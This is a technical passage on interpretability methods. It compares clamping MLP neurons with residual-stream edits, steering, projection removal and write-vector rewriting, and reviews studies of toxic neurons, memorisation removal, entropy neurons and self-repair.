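Replacing the whole MLP output with zero is simpler than clamping one neuron. RMSNorm maps the zero vector to zero, so the MLP adds nothing to the residual stream, as in a pre-norm model. Vicidomini could therefore use the same whole-layer ablations on Gemma 2 as on Qwen and Llama. The equivalent residual edit subtracts the normalised output, g ⊙ m/RMS(m).

This requires a normalisation with no learned shift. LayerNorm adds its shift β at the end, so a zeroed layer would still write β. An output bias b in the MLP also prevents a zeroed layer from writing zero. If the researcher sets all the activations to zero, b alone reaches the normalisation, which scales it up to full length. A bias of (0.01, 0) would become about (1.41, 0).

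Ablating most of a layer can have a very different effect from ablating all of it. If only neuron 2 in the example stays active, the layer writes (1, 1), and would write almost the same vector if that neuron's activation were 0.01 instead of 1. The write disappears only when the output is zero or so small that the tiny constant under the square root matters.

### Parallel blocks

Some models, such as Microsoft's phi-2, run attention and the MLP side by side on the same input instead of one after the other:

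r_out = r + Attention(Norm(r)) + MLP(Norm(r))

In a parallel block, the clamp still changes r_out by exactly (c − h_i) w_i, and the researcher can add this vector to the MLP's output or to the stream after the block. The block has no point between attention and the MLP at which to insert an edit. Vicidomini notes that one can compute r + Attention(Norm(r)), but that the model never passes through that state. It is also easier to combine a clamp with an edit to an attention head in the same block. Changing the head's output doesn't affect the activations of the block's MLP neurons, so an activation recorded before that change is still correct.

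### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by a router weight π_e. A clamp on neuron i in expert e therefore changes the stream by

π_e (c − h_i) w_i

if the router picks expert e, and by nothing otherwise. Take a neuron whose activation is 3 and which a researcher clamps to 1. If the router weight is 0.25, the matching addition is −0.5w_i. On a token where the activation is the same but the weight is 0.1, it is −0.2w_i. The router reads the layer's input, so the clamp doesn't affect its choice in that layer.

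Most tokens never reach a given routed expert. Marin's base model from November 2026, for instance, sends each token to 8 of 384 routed experts, so an average routed expert processes about 2% of tokens. Adding a multiple of w_i at every token would therefore change the residual stream at tokens the neuron never processes. Many models, including Marin's, also have shared experts, which process every token and behave like an ordinary MLP.

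Some models multiply the sum by further factors. The Granite models in Vicidomini's study multiply each layer's output by a constant λ, so the addition becomes λ π_e (c − h_i) w_i. Normalisation inside the layer complicates the formula more. Raschka describes an October 2026 model from Meta that normalises each expert's output before combining them, so a clamp rescales what the other neurons in its own expert write, but not what the other experts write. In the Gemma 4 code of MaxText, a library for training language models, the layer sums the routed experts' outputs, normalises that sum, and then adds the shared experts' output. In that normalisation, a clamp in one routed expert rescales what all the routed experts write, but not what the shared experts write.

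### Models with a different residual stream

DeepSeek V4 has four parallel residual streams instead of one. In *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, Raschka explains that each layer reads a combination of the four and that a learned mapping distributes its output back over them. If the mapping gives stream k the weight β_k, clamping neuron i to c equals adding β_k (c − h_i) w_i to each stream k, with the β_k taken from the same run.

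In the two smallest Gemma 4 models, each block computes one more update from the residual stream after the MLP's write and adds it to the stream. An edit at the end of the block comes too late to affect this update, so to match clamping the neuron, the edit has to go directly after the MLP's write.

Other models use the same layer more than once. GLM-5.4, also from November 2026, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice for each token, and a gate controls how much of each pass's update enters the stream. A neuron in one of those layers has two activations per token. Clamping it on both passes takes two additions to the stream, each multiplied by that pass's gate. The second addition must use the neuron's second-pass activation, computed with the first edit in place.

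### A numerical test

Documentation sometimes omits an extra normalisation or multiplier, so it is worth measuring whether the equality holds in a given model. Vicidomini first checks that the recorded attention and MLP outputs add up to the change in the stream across each block. On Gemma 2, hooks on the attention and MLP modules themselves gave a median relative error of 0.94. Moving the hooks to the outputs of the second normalisations reduced the error to 8.0 × 10⁻⁸. Names in the code don't reliably indicate what a normalisation acts on, because post_attention_layernorm normalises attention's output in Gemma 2 but the MLP's input in Llama and Qwen.

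Once this check passes, a researcher can run both edits and one unedited pass on the same text, saving the stream right after the edited block each time. This gives r_clamp, r_add and r_base. The error is

‖r_clamp − r_add‖ / ‖r_clamp − r_base‖

An error near zero means the edits match, and adding nothing gives an error of 1. In the normalised example, the fixed-divisor prediction (−1.2, 0) has an error of 1.26, which is worse than making no edit.

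Dividing the error by the change in the stream is important because the stream is much longer than the change. Neuron 832 in Jones's study typically adds a vector of length 0.16 to a stream of length 189. If the researcher zeroed that neuron and divided the error by the stream's length, even failing to make the residual edit would look like an error of less than 0.1%.

Vicidomini runs such checks in 32-bit precision, since subtracting two large, nearly equal vectors magnifies rounding errors. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many models use by default, is too coarse. If a stream of length 189 is spread evenly over 896 entries, each entry is about 6.3, and bfloat16 values near 6.3 are about 0.03 apart. Neuron 832's contribution changes a typical entry by about 0.005, so rounding would erase much of it.

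The test should cover many tokens and several clamp values, and it should report the median error because the ratio becomes unstable wherever the clamp barely changes the stream. In a mixture-of-experts model, it should also include tokens for which the router skips the neuron's expert, since both edits should leave the stream unchanged there. If the streams agree right after the block but the logits differ noticeably, rounding may have changed which of two nearly tied experts a later router selected.

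## Residual edits that resemble a clamp but differ from it

Clamping neuron i to c adds (c − h_i) w_i to the residual stream, with a coefficient that depends on the input. Three other common edits also use the write vector w_i, and each can match a clamp on one token but differ from it on the next. Steering adds a fixed multiple αw_i. Projection removal deletes the stream's component along w_i. Column rewriting replaces w_i in the weights with another vector w_i′.

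The table applies the four edits to the two-dimensional example, where the incoming stream is (1, 2) and the write vectors are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, −1). Neurons 2 and 3 have activations 1 and 2 on both tokens. Neuron 1's activation is 3 on token A and 1 on token B, so the unedited streams are (8, 1) and (4, 1). In the formulas, r is the stream after the MLP's write and ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1.

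| Edit to neuron 1 or its direction | Vector added to the stream | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp to c = 0 | (c − h_i) w_i | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Steering with α = −3 | αw_i | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Projection removal | −(r · ŵ_i) ŵ_i | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Write vector changed to (0, 2) | h_i (w_i′ − w_i) | (2, 7) | (2, 3) |
| Write vector changed to (0, 0) | −h_i w_i | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

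Steering matches the clamp only where h_i = c − α. The fixed addition (−6, 0) overshoots by 4 units on token B because neuron 1 writes only 2 units along the first axis there.

Projection removal gives the same result as clamping the neuron to zero only if everything else in the stream cancels out along w_i. Here the incoming stream and neuron 2 each contribute 1 unit in that direction, so projection removal gives (0, 1), while clamping to zero gives (2, 1). Projection removal is equivalent here to clamping neuron 1 to −1, where its output cancels the rest of the stream in that direction. If the rest had contributed 10 units, the equivalent clamp value would be −5.

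Setting a neuron's write vector w_i to zero is equivalent to zero-ablating the neuron at every position and on every input. Replacing w_i with any other vector w_i′ leaves a contribution h_i w_i′ that varies with the activation h_i, so the edit matches a clamp to c only where h_i w_i′ = c w_i. Replacing the write vector also has no effect where the activation is zero, whereas steering still adds αw_i there.

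Steering and projection removal make the same edit when the residual stream's component along w_i equals −α times the length of w_i, as it would on token A with α = −4. Steering and rewriting make the same edit if w_i′ = kw_i for some number k and h_i (k − 1) = α.

### When a fixed addition is a good substitute

Steering matches the clamp on average when α = c − h̄, where h̄ is the neuron's mean activation. On each token, the steered stream differs from the clamped one by (h_i − h̄) w_i, so the typical error is the standard deviation of the activation times the length of w_i. Suppose neuron 1 has an activation of 3 on half of all tokens and 1 on the other half. Steering with α = −2 matches a zero clamp on average, but the neuron's net contribution is (2, 0) where its activation is 3 and (−2, 0) where its activation is 1.

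The error is small if the activation is nearly constant. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found such a case in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model whose reasoning tends to loop until it runs out of tokens. Syed trained sparse weight edits to stop the loops, and most of the gradient's changes were in four columns of the output matrices of the first three attention layers. The layer multiplies each column by a single number, which Syed calls a channel, and adds the result to the stream, so the columns work like write vectors. The means of the four channels were 5 to 40 times as large as their standard deviations, whereas the median channel in those layers had a standard deviation four to nine times its mean.

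Changing the column of a nearly constant channel by Δ adds almost the same vector, the channel's mean times Δ, at every token. To test this, Syed trained an edit confined to the four columns and compared it with adding one fixed vector in each of the three layers of the unedited model. On 38 recorded reasoning texts, the two versions ranked the same next token highest 98.1% of the time, compared with 93.2% for the unedited model. On 96 mathematics problems, the fixed vectors gave 45.8% correct answers, the edited columns 42.7% and the unedited model 11.5%. However, the model finished its reasoning on 57 problems with the fixed vectors, compared with 69 with the edited columns.

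*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) states that weights cannot absorb a fixed addition, because the addition does not depend on the activations. This holds for a weight matrix in general, but an MLP with an output bias can store αw_i exactly in that bias. Syed's edit comes close to storing it in a model without biases.

### Projection removal and overlapping write vectors

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* also gives a version of projection removal that changes the weights. For a direction d of length 1, it replaces W_out with

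W_out′ = W_out − d dᵀ W_out

so that the layer no longer writes along d. With d = (1, 0), the MLP's output on token A changes from (7, −1) to (0, −1), and the stream becomes (1, 1). This differs from both the clamp's (2, 1) and the stream edit's (0, 1). The clamp removes only neuron 1's contribution and the weight edit removes what the whole layer wrote along d, but the incoming stream still has 1 unit there. To reproduce projection removal on the stream, a researcher would have to make the same change to the embeddings and to every attention and MLP output, including any biases.

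The gap between a clamp and projection removal is usually large because many parts of the model write to a stream with few dimensions. In d dimensions, a random vector of length 1 has a component of about 1/√d along any given direction. If N neurons write random vectors of equal length, their sum has a component along w_i that is about √(N/d) times neuron i's own contribution. Each layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B has 4,864 neurons and writes to 896 dimensions, which gives a factor of 2.3 for one layer alone.

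The gap is probably wider for neuron 832, which Jones studied in that model. The stream has a typical length of 189, so if it pointed in a random direction relative to the neuron's write vector, its component along that vector would be about 189/√896 = 6.3. Projection removal would then delete almost forty times the 0.16 that the neuron typically writes. Real streams do not point in random directions, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but there is no reason to expect the other contributions to cancel.

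No edit that uses only the stream can separate these contributions. Adila and colleagues show this for linear edits. Where the incoming stream and the MLP's output lie in the same direction, a linear function of their sum must change both in the same proportion. In a Llama 3.2 model, they found that the norm of the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% of the norm of the block's full output, depending on the layer.

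Activation patching has the same problem. Copying neuron i's activation from a source run into a base run adds (h_i^source − h_i^base) w_i. Copying the stream's component along w_i adds

((r^source − r^base) · ŵ_i) ŵ_i

which also includes every other difference between the two runs in that direction. Take token A as the base run, and suppose that in the source run neuron 2 has an activation of 4 instead of 1 but everything else is the same. The source stream is (11, 4). Patching neuron 1 changes nothing because its activation is 3 in both runs. Patching the stream along neuron 1's write vector turns (8, 1) into (11, 1), and the entire change comes from neuron 2. A large effect from patching along w_i is therefore not evidence that neuron i caused the difference between the runs.

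### Toxic write vectors

Research on toxic text shows how much these edits can differ from a clamp in practice. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments from the final residual stream, then looked for write vectors that point in nearly the same direction as the probe. One of the closest vectors, from neuron 770 in layer 19, mostly promotes swear words.

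Lee and colleagues subtracted a fixed multiple of this write vector from the last layer's stream while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's direction instead lowered it to 0.245. Both results show that these directions influence toxicity, but the first does not measure how much toxicity neuron 770 causes. The subtraction was the same at every token, whatever the neuron's activation, and it came after several later layers had read what the neuron wrote. Lee and colleagues also chose the multiple to bring perplexity to about 23.3, compared with 21.7 for the unedited model, rather than to match the neuron's activation.

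The target perplexity came from a copy of the model that the researchers had trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text in a pair relative to the other. DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. The write vectors barely changed, but the activations of the toxic neurons fell. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to avoid activating these neurons. When they multiplied the input rows of seven of them by 10, the score rose again to 0.458.

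Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this explanation with clamps in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (first posted in November 2024). They took the 256 neurons whose write vectors best matched a toxicity probe and set their activations in the pre-DPO model to their post-DPO averages. For comparison, they subtracted a fixed multiple of the probe's direction from the final residual stream. The table gives the average toxicity scores, which come from a different classifier than the earlier study's.

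| | GPT-2 medium (2019) | Mistral-7B (2023) | Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | Gemma-2-2B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.545 | 0.507 | 0.496 | 0.488 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.191 | 0.241 | 0.245 |
| 256 toxic neurons clamped | 0.465 | 0.455 | 0.488 | 0.482 |
| Probe direction subtracted | 0.310 | 0.350 | 0.335 | 0.260 |

The clamps reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, whereas the subtraction reproduced between half and 94% of it. The subtraction can reproduce more because it also counteracts what thousands of other neurons and the attention layers write along the direction. But it also raised log-perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B from 1.94 to 2.72, while the clamps left it unchanged.

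DPO's effect was spread across the network. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons wrote less along the toxic direction after DPO, and the rest wrote more. When every neuron that wrote less was clamped to its post-DPO average, the scores fell to between 0.138 and 0.278. In GPT-2 medium and Mistral-7B, this lowered the scores more than DPO did, probably because the clamps left out the neurons that wrote more.

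### Negative activations

Many of the neurons in that study had negative average activations, about half in the three newer models and 87% in GPT-2 medium. For such a neuron, adding its write vector and strengthening its effect are opposite changes. Suppose a neuron's write vector w_i points towards toxicity and its activation is −0.1. The neuron writes −0.1w_i, which makes the output less toxic. Zeroing the activation adds 0.1w_i and makes the output more toxic, while doubling it adds −0.1w_i and makes the output less toxic. Subtracting w_i also lowers toxicity, because it strengthens the neuron's existing contribution. It is therefore wrong to describe the subtraction as "removing a toxic neuron", since the neuron was already reducing toxicity.

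The activation's sign also matters when the weights change, because the activation multiplies any change in the write vector. In GPT-2 medium, Lee and colleagues found that DPO had shifted most write vectors in the layers before neuron 770 in the direction opposite to the residual stream's shift. Most of those neurons had small negative activations, so the changes to their write vectors pushed the stream in the direction it shifted. Comparing only the weights would have suggested that DPO pushed the stream in the opposite direction.

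Yang and colleagues took the sign into account when they tried to reproduce DPO's effect without training. They sorted neurons by whether the write vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and by the sign of the activation. They then changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, shrinking them where the neuron wrote towards toxicity and enlarging them where it wrote away from it. Toxicity scores fell to between 0.125 and 0.241, as low as or lower than with DPO in all four models. Text quality suffered somewhat. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap between the model's continuations and the original Wikipedia text fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

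In gated models, some of these categories are equivalent. A neuron with a toxic write vector and a negative activation is the same as one with an anti-toxic write vector and a positive activation, because reversing both signs describes the same neuron. The group sizes are consistent with this. Among the Mistral-7B neurons that wrote less along the toxic direction after DPO, 20.3% had toxic write vectors and negative activations, and 20.2% had anti-toxic write vectors and positive activations. In GPT-2 medium, which has no gate, the corresponding shares were 39.1% and 3.2%. The sorting is also only approximate for Gemma 2, because it ignores the gains of the normalisation after the MLP.

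Later work on other models supports the view that DPO makes small, widespread changes. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO with a method that trains a model to erase toxic content from its internal representations. DPO's changes were smaller and spread over more tokens and layers, while the other method mainly changed the deeper layers at the toxic tokens.

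In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) examined five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and found the strongest signals of toxicity in early layers of TinyLlama but in late layers of Llama-3.2-3B. They edited the output matrices so that the layers subtract a fixed vector in proportion to how closely the activations resemble the average for toxic prompts. Editing the MLPs reduced the share of unsafe outputs by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B. Editing only the attention layers increased it by 4.6 and 3.6 points, respectively.

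### Rewriting write vectors to add something new

Because a rewritten neuron still responds to its input, column rewriting can add a vector only in certain contexts. Koltcov and colleagues had an AI agent edit Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct so that its formulas would match the notation of reference answers. In one run, the agent found 85 neurons in the last layer whose activations, combined with weights v_j, showed when the model was about to choose between two ways of typing a formula. It then added v_j u to each neuron's write vector, up to a constant factor, where u is a single direction that favours the desired notation. The layer's output changes by

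u Σ v_j h_j

so the model adds u only where the weighted sum is large. For polynomial equations, the score for matching the reference notation rose from 0.363 to 0.884, while random edits of similar size changed scores by less than 0.01. The share of correct solutions hardly changed. Clamping these neurons could not have the same effect, because none of them originally wrote along u.

Syed analysed another edit of this kind, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made to Qwen3.5-0.8B to stop its reasoning loops. The edit changed the write vectors of 64 neurons in each of two MLP layers, using one direction u of length 1 in each layer:

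w_i′ = w_i − 6 (u · w_i) u

With a factor of 1 instead of 6, this would be projection removal applied only to those neurons. The factor of 6 multiplies each write vector's component along u by −5, which reverses and amplifies what the neurons write in that direction. The amount they wrote along u varied from token to token by roughly as much as its mean and was 40% to 56% larger in looping texts than in finished ones. Because of this variation, a fixed vector could not reproduce this edit, although one could reproduce the edit in the nearly constant channels.

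### Output vector editing

To stop a model from reciting its training text, Hakimi and colleagues edit neurons' write vectors rather than zeroing their activations, so as to keep the neurons' other contributions. In principle, this lets a researcher change a neuron's effect on one token's score without changing its other effects.

Ignoring the final normalisation, neuron i adds h_i (e_t · w_i) to the score of the token t that the model should stop producing, where e_t is the token's output embedding. The method aims to replace this contribution with one of the opposite sign that is 20 times as large, without changing any other token's score. No write vector can do this exactly, because OLMo-7B has about 50,000 tokens and only 4,096 dimensions. The method therefore computes the least-squares compromise, which achieves some fraction f_t of the requested change. A contribution that used to favour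 the token is multiplied by

1 − 21f_t

If f_t is 0.2, the neuron suppresses the token 3.2 times as strongly as it used to promote it. If f_t is below 1/21, or about 0.048, the neuron's contribution shrinks but still promotes the token, so zeroing the neuron would suppress the token more. The fraction depends only on the token, and it helps explain which edits work. In a version that edited the model at a single point in each passage, all 28 passages with a typical fraction below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of those with a fraction of at least 0.2.

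For their main test, the researchers collected 6,831 candidate passages from the training data of OLMo-7B, a model from 2024. They kept the 634 for which the model, given only the preceding text, closely reproduced the next 20 tokens. After editing the model for each passage, they generated 21 continuations with different decoding methods and counted the passage as recoverable if any came close to the original. They restored the weights before the next passage.

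| Edit | Passages still recoverable | Errors where the same tokens are correct | Divergence on random text (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, at most 5 changes | 24.45% | 19.31% | 0.432 |
| Zeroing the selected write vectors | 71.92% | 4.65% | 1.499 |
| Steering with a fixed vector | 28.39% | 7.80% | 68.181 |
| REVS | 32.02% | 4.06% | 0.079 |

The second column of numbers gives the share of other contexts where the original model correctly predicted one of the edited tokens but the edited model did not. The last column shows how much the predictions changed on unrelated text. REVS is an earlier method that also edits write vectors, lowering the target token's rank in small steps. It made about 376 changes per passage, compared with five for the new method.

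The comparison with zeroing only partly supports rewriting. Rewriting suppressed far more passages and disturbed random text less than a third as much, even though both edits changed the same neurons. But rewriting can turn a contribution against the token, while zeroing can only remove it, so some of the advantage comes from the edit being stronger, not more selective. Rewriting also caused about four times as many errors in contexts that needed the same tokens. Allowing 20 changes per passage reduced the recoverable share to 2.05% but raised those errors to 53.34%.

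The steering baseline subtracted a fixed vector from the residual stream after block 25. This vector was half the difference between the average residual stream for memorised passages and the average for ordinary Wikipedia text. Steering stopped nearly as many recitations as neuron rewriting did, but it changed predictions on random text more than 150 times as much. The steering vector has the same size on every token, whereas rewriting a neuron changes the stream only slightly where the neuron's activation is small.

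Side effects also build up when the edits stay in the model. After edits for 50 passages, perplexity on ordinary text rose by an average of 1.3 from 16.59. After 100, it ranged from 18.1 to 124.2, depending on the order of the edits, while REVS kept it below 19.2. On three other models, REVS also suppressed more passages. In Llama2-7B, REVS left 14% recoverable, compared with 57.67% for the new method with five changes. But REVS lowered accuracy on three general tests by 4 to 9 percentage points, while the new method hardly affected it.

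## What later layers do with the same write

After a clamp or its matching residual addition, every later layer receives the same stream, so the two edits have the same effect on the output. That effect depends on the write vector, on how later attention and MLP layers respond to the change, and on how the final normalisation rescales the stream. The output can therefore stay almost unchanged after a large write, and every probability can change even if the write is orthogonal to every token's unembedding vector.

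### Total and direct effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes these possibilities with two terms from the study of causation. The total effect of an edit is the change in the output when all later computation responds to the edit. The direct effect is the change in the output when a researcher keeps every other value, including the divisor of the final normalisation, the same as in the unedited run.

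For a neuron clamped to c, the direct effect on the logit of token t is

(c − h_i)(e_t · w_i) / σ

where σ is the frozen divisor and e_t is the token's output embedding with the normalisation's gain multiplied in. Direct logit attribution uses this product to estimate a component's effect from a single unedited run. Measuring the total effect requires running the edited model.

For a neuron in the last MLP layer, only the final normalisation can make the two effects differ. A neuron in an earlier layer also affects the later layers at its own token and, through attention, at later tokens. Its effect on the predictions at those later tokens is entirely indirect.

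### A write that no logit reads

Suppose the stream has three dimensions and the logits read only the first two. The final stream is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. A neuron in the last layer has the write vector (0, 0, 4) and an activation of 0. Clamping the activation to 3 changes the stream to (3, 4, 12), which has length 13.

The clamp has no direct effect on any logit. But RMSNorm divides by a number proportional to the stream's length, so the first two coordinates shrink, and every difference between logits falls to 5/13 of its previous value. If there are two candidate tokens and one leads by 3.46, the clamp reduces the lead to 1.33 and the leading token's probability from 97% to 79%. The ranking stays the same, as it does when the sampling temperature is raised. Adding (0, 0, 12) to the stream has exactly the same effect as the clamp.

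The same write can also make the model more confident, depending on what else is in the stream. If other components had already written −12 to the third coordinate, adding 12 would reduce the stream's length from 13 to 5 and multiply every logit difference by 2.6.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much error a frozen divisor causes. They subtracted each attention head's output from the final stream of GPT-2 small and compared the resulting logit change with the estimate from direct logit attribution. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect. They call the change with a recomputed divisor the "direct effect", whereas McGrath and colleagues use that term for the change with a frozen one. A reported direct effect is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher states whether the divisor was frozen.

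Baroni and colleagues also made versions of GPT-2 without this problem. They replaced the variable divisor in each LayerNorm with a constant, one layer at a time, and trained the model further after each replacement. The discrepancy was zero in the resulting version of GPT-2 small, as it must be when the map from the final stream to the logits is linear.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in real models behave much like the one in the example. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) examined neurons with unusually large weights, because training penalises large weights and they should persist only if they are useful. In a GPT-2 medium model, neuron 945 in the last layer had the 15th-largest weights, yet its write vector affected the logits more uniformly than any other neuron's. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities,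 so this neuron would appear to do almost nothing under direct logit attribution.

Gurnee and colleagues clamped the neuron to a series of values and compared the effects with those of clamping 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the final divisor and the entropy of the predictions (how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens), but barely changed the rank of the correct next token. They called this an entropy neuron. Neuron 2882 in the layer before writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886), and clamping it to higher values lowered the entropy. They cautioned that clamping does not show how the model normally uses these neurons. In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation reduced the entropy.

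Stolfo and colleagues tested how much a neuron's effect on the loss depends on LayerNorm. In GPT-2 small, they set the activation of each of six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons to its average. They measured the average absolute change in the loss over 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the LayerNorm divisor free to change and once with it frozen. The two results did not differ significantly for the random neurons. For the entropy neurons, freezing the divisor removed much of the effect, in some cases leaving only a small fraction.

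This happens because the matrix that turns GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream into 50,257 logits shrinks about a dozen directions almost to zero, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in six other models, including LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B.

One of the six, neuron 2378 in GPT-2 small's last layer, makes the model less confident when text repeats. The researchers repeated passages of 100 tokens and, during the second copy, capped the neuron's activation at its average on the first. The entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

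The models without LayerNorm provide another test. Baroni and colleagues set three entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium to their averages, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The loss changed in the original model but not in the version without LayerNorm. The proposed mechanism predicts this, since a constant divisor leaves these neurons no way to rescale the logits. However, the effect had already shrunk considerably in a control model that received the same extra training but kept LayerNorm, so removing LayerNorm does not account for the whole difference.

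The version without LayerNorm was also more confident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. Its calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.034, up from about 0.02. Baroni and colleagues suspect the loss of the entropy neurons is only part of the reason.

### Entropy neurons and conflicting information

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, studied prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 normally completed this prompt with "English", but it answered "Japanese" when the researchers set 12 entropy neurons to their average values.

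Such switches were rare. When Phi-1.5 had originally given neither its learned answer nor the one in the prompt, ablating the entropy neurons switched it to the prompt's answer in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% for random sets of 12 neurons. When it had originally given its learned answer, the rates were 0.4% and 0.2%. Ablating the entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more often than ablating about 99% of random sets in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but only 92.5% in Pythia-1.4B and 91% in Mistral-7B.

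Rescaling alone cannot explain these switches in a model like Llama-3-8B. Its final normalisation has no learned shift, so changing the divisor multiplies all logits by the same positive number and the top token stays the same. Tighidet and colleagues always took the top token and ablated only last-layer neurons, so any changed answer must come from the neurons' direct effect on the logits. That effect is small, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

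It is also unclear how much entropy neurons contribute to differences in confidence between models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, before and after a model was further trained to follow instructions, and concluded that these neurons cannot explain the change in confidence. But it compared only weights, and the activations could change while the write vectors stay almost the same, as with the toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium.

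### Edits that reach only one later component

Neuron 3594 in layer 4 of the same GPT-2 medium model changes how much an attention head in the next layer writes. An attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the current and earlier tokens, then writes a weighted sum of vectors computed from them. Heads often put most of this weight on the first token, whose vector is usually very short. In this model, the median head's output for the first token is 19.4 times smaller than its average output for other tokens. A head that attends almost entirely to the first token therefore writes very little.

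Gurnee and colleagues looked for write vectors that would increase a head's attention to the first token. In layer 4, neuron 3594 had the highest score for head 0 in layer 5. When they deleted the neuron's contribution from that head's input alone, the head attended less to the first token and wrote a longer vector wherever the neuron had been active. The neuron's activation therefore reduces how much the head writes. Multiplying the neuron's write vector by the output embeddings would not reveal this effect.

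Unlike a clamp, a path-specific edit changes a neuron's contribution for only some of the later components that read it. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, neuron 1 contributes (6, 0) to the stream (8, 1), so zeroing it gives all later layers (2, 1). A path-specific edit can give one head (2, 1) while every other component still reads (8, 1). Adding a vector to the shared stream can't do this, because it changes what every later component reads. The equality still holds within the path, because adding (−6, 0) to the head's copy of the stream is the same as zeroing the neuron in that copy.

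*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) formalises this by duplicating any part of the network whose output several components use, so that researchers can edit each component's copy separately. Researchers still have to decide which paths to leave open. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studies how GPT-2 small picks the right name in a sentence. Its procedure freezes the other attention heads but recomputes the MLPs and normalisations, so an effect it attributes to the path between two heads can pass through an MLP.

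Path-specific edits can distinguish cases that look the same under a clamp. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example with two cases. In the first, component A affects the output C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, while B strengthens or cancels the signal. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish the two, but editing the direct path from A to C can, because that path has an effect only in the second case.

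### Compensation by later layers

McGrath and colleagues found that later layers often cancel part of an ablation's effect. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, ablating the layer did less damage than removing only its direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of an input they might need.

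When the researchers ablated an attention layer, later layers compensated in two ways. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the predicted token, which the researchers called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the predicted token's logit, also lowered it less. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

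Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In Pythia-410M, self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation.

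They attributed possibly 30% of self-repair to the final normalisation alone. If the divisor changes from S to S′ and no later layer responds, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the direct effect and the logit is measured relative to the average over all tokens. Suppose the logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a shift of about 2% in the divisor hides more than half of the lost contribution. In one head of Pythia-160M, at the tokens where its direct effect was largest, zeroing the head always reduced the divisor. Replacing its output with the average reduced it on 98.75% of those tokens.

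Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components are already at work in the unedited model, although the word "repair" suggests that they switch on after damage. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two MLP neurons in each that carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. They moved those neurons' activations in steps from their values on one statement to their values on its opposite, and measured how much 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the answer at each step.

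The contributions of 68 of the 81 components followed an approximately straight line, whereas a component that switched on after a loss would contribute a constant amount up to some point and then jump. Of these 68 lines, 52 sloped against the main neurons. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, neuron 7088 in layer 38 normally worked against the correct answer, with a summed contribution of −2.1 logits over a true and a false statement. When the main neurons took their values from the opposite statement, its contribution became +1.1. The neuron was responding to the main neurons in both cases. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between reasonably well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

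Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. The newer results do not refute this for ordinary text, because they come mainly from one task and from components chosen because they write words related to truth. They do show that compensation can happen without anything detecting damage. In these experiments, the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the later components that Ahmad and colleagues audited. They say this figure does not carry over to deletions, which are more likely to reduce the norm of the residual stream.

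### Layers that cancel the previous layer's write

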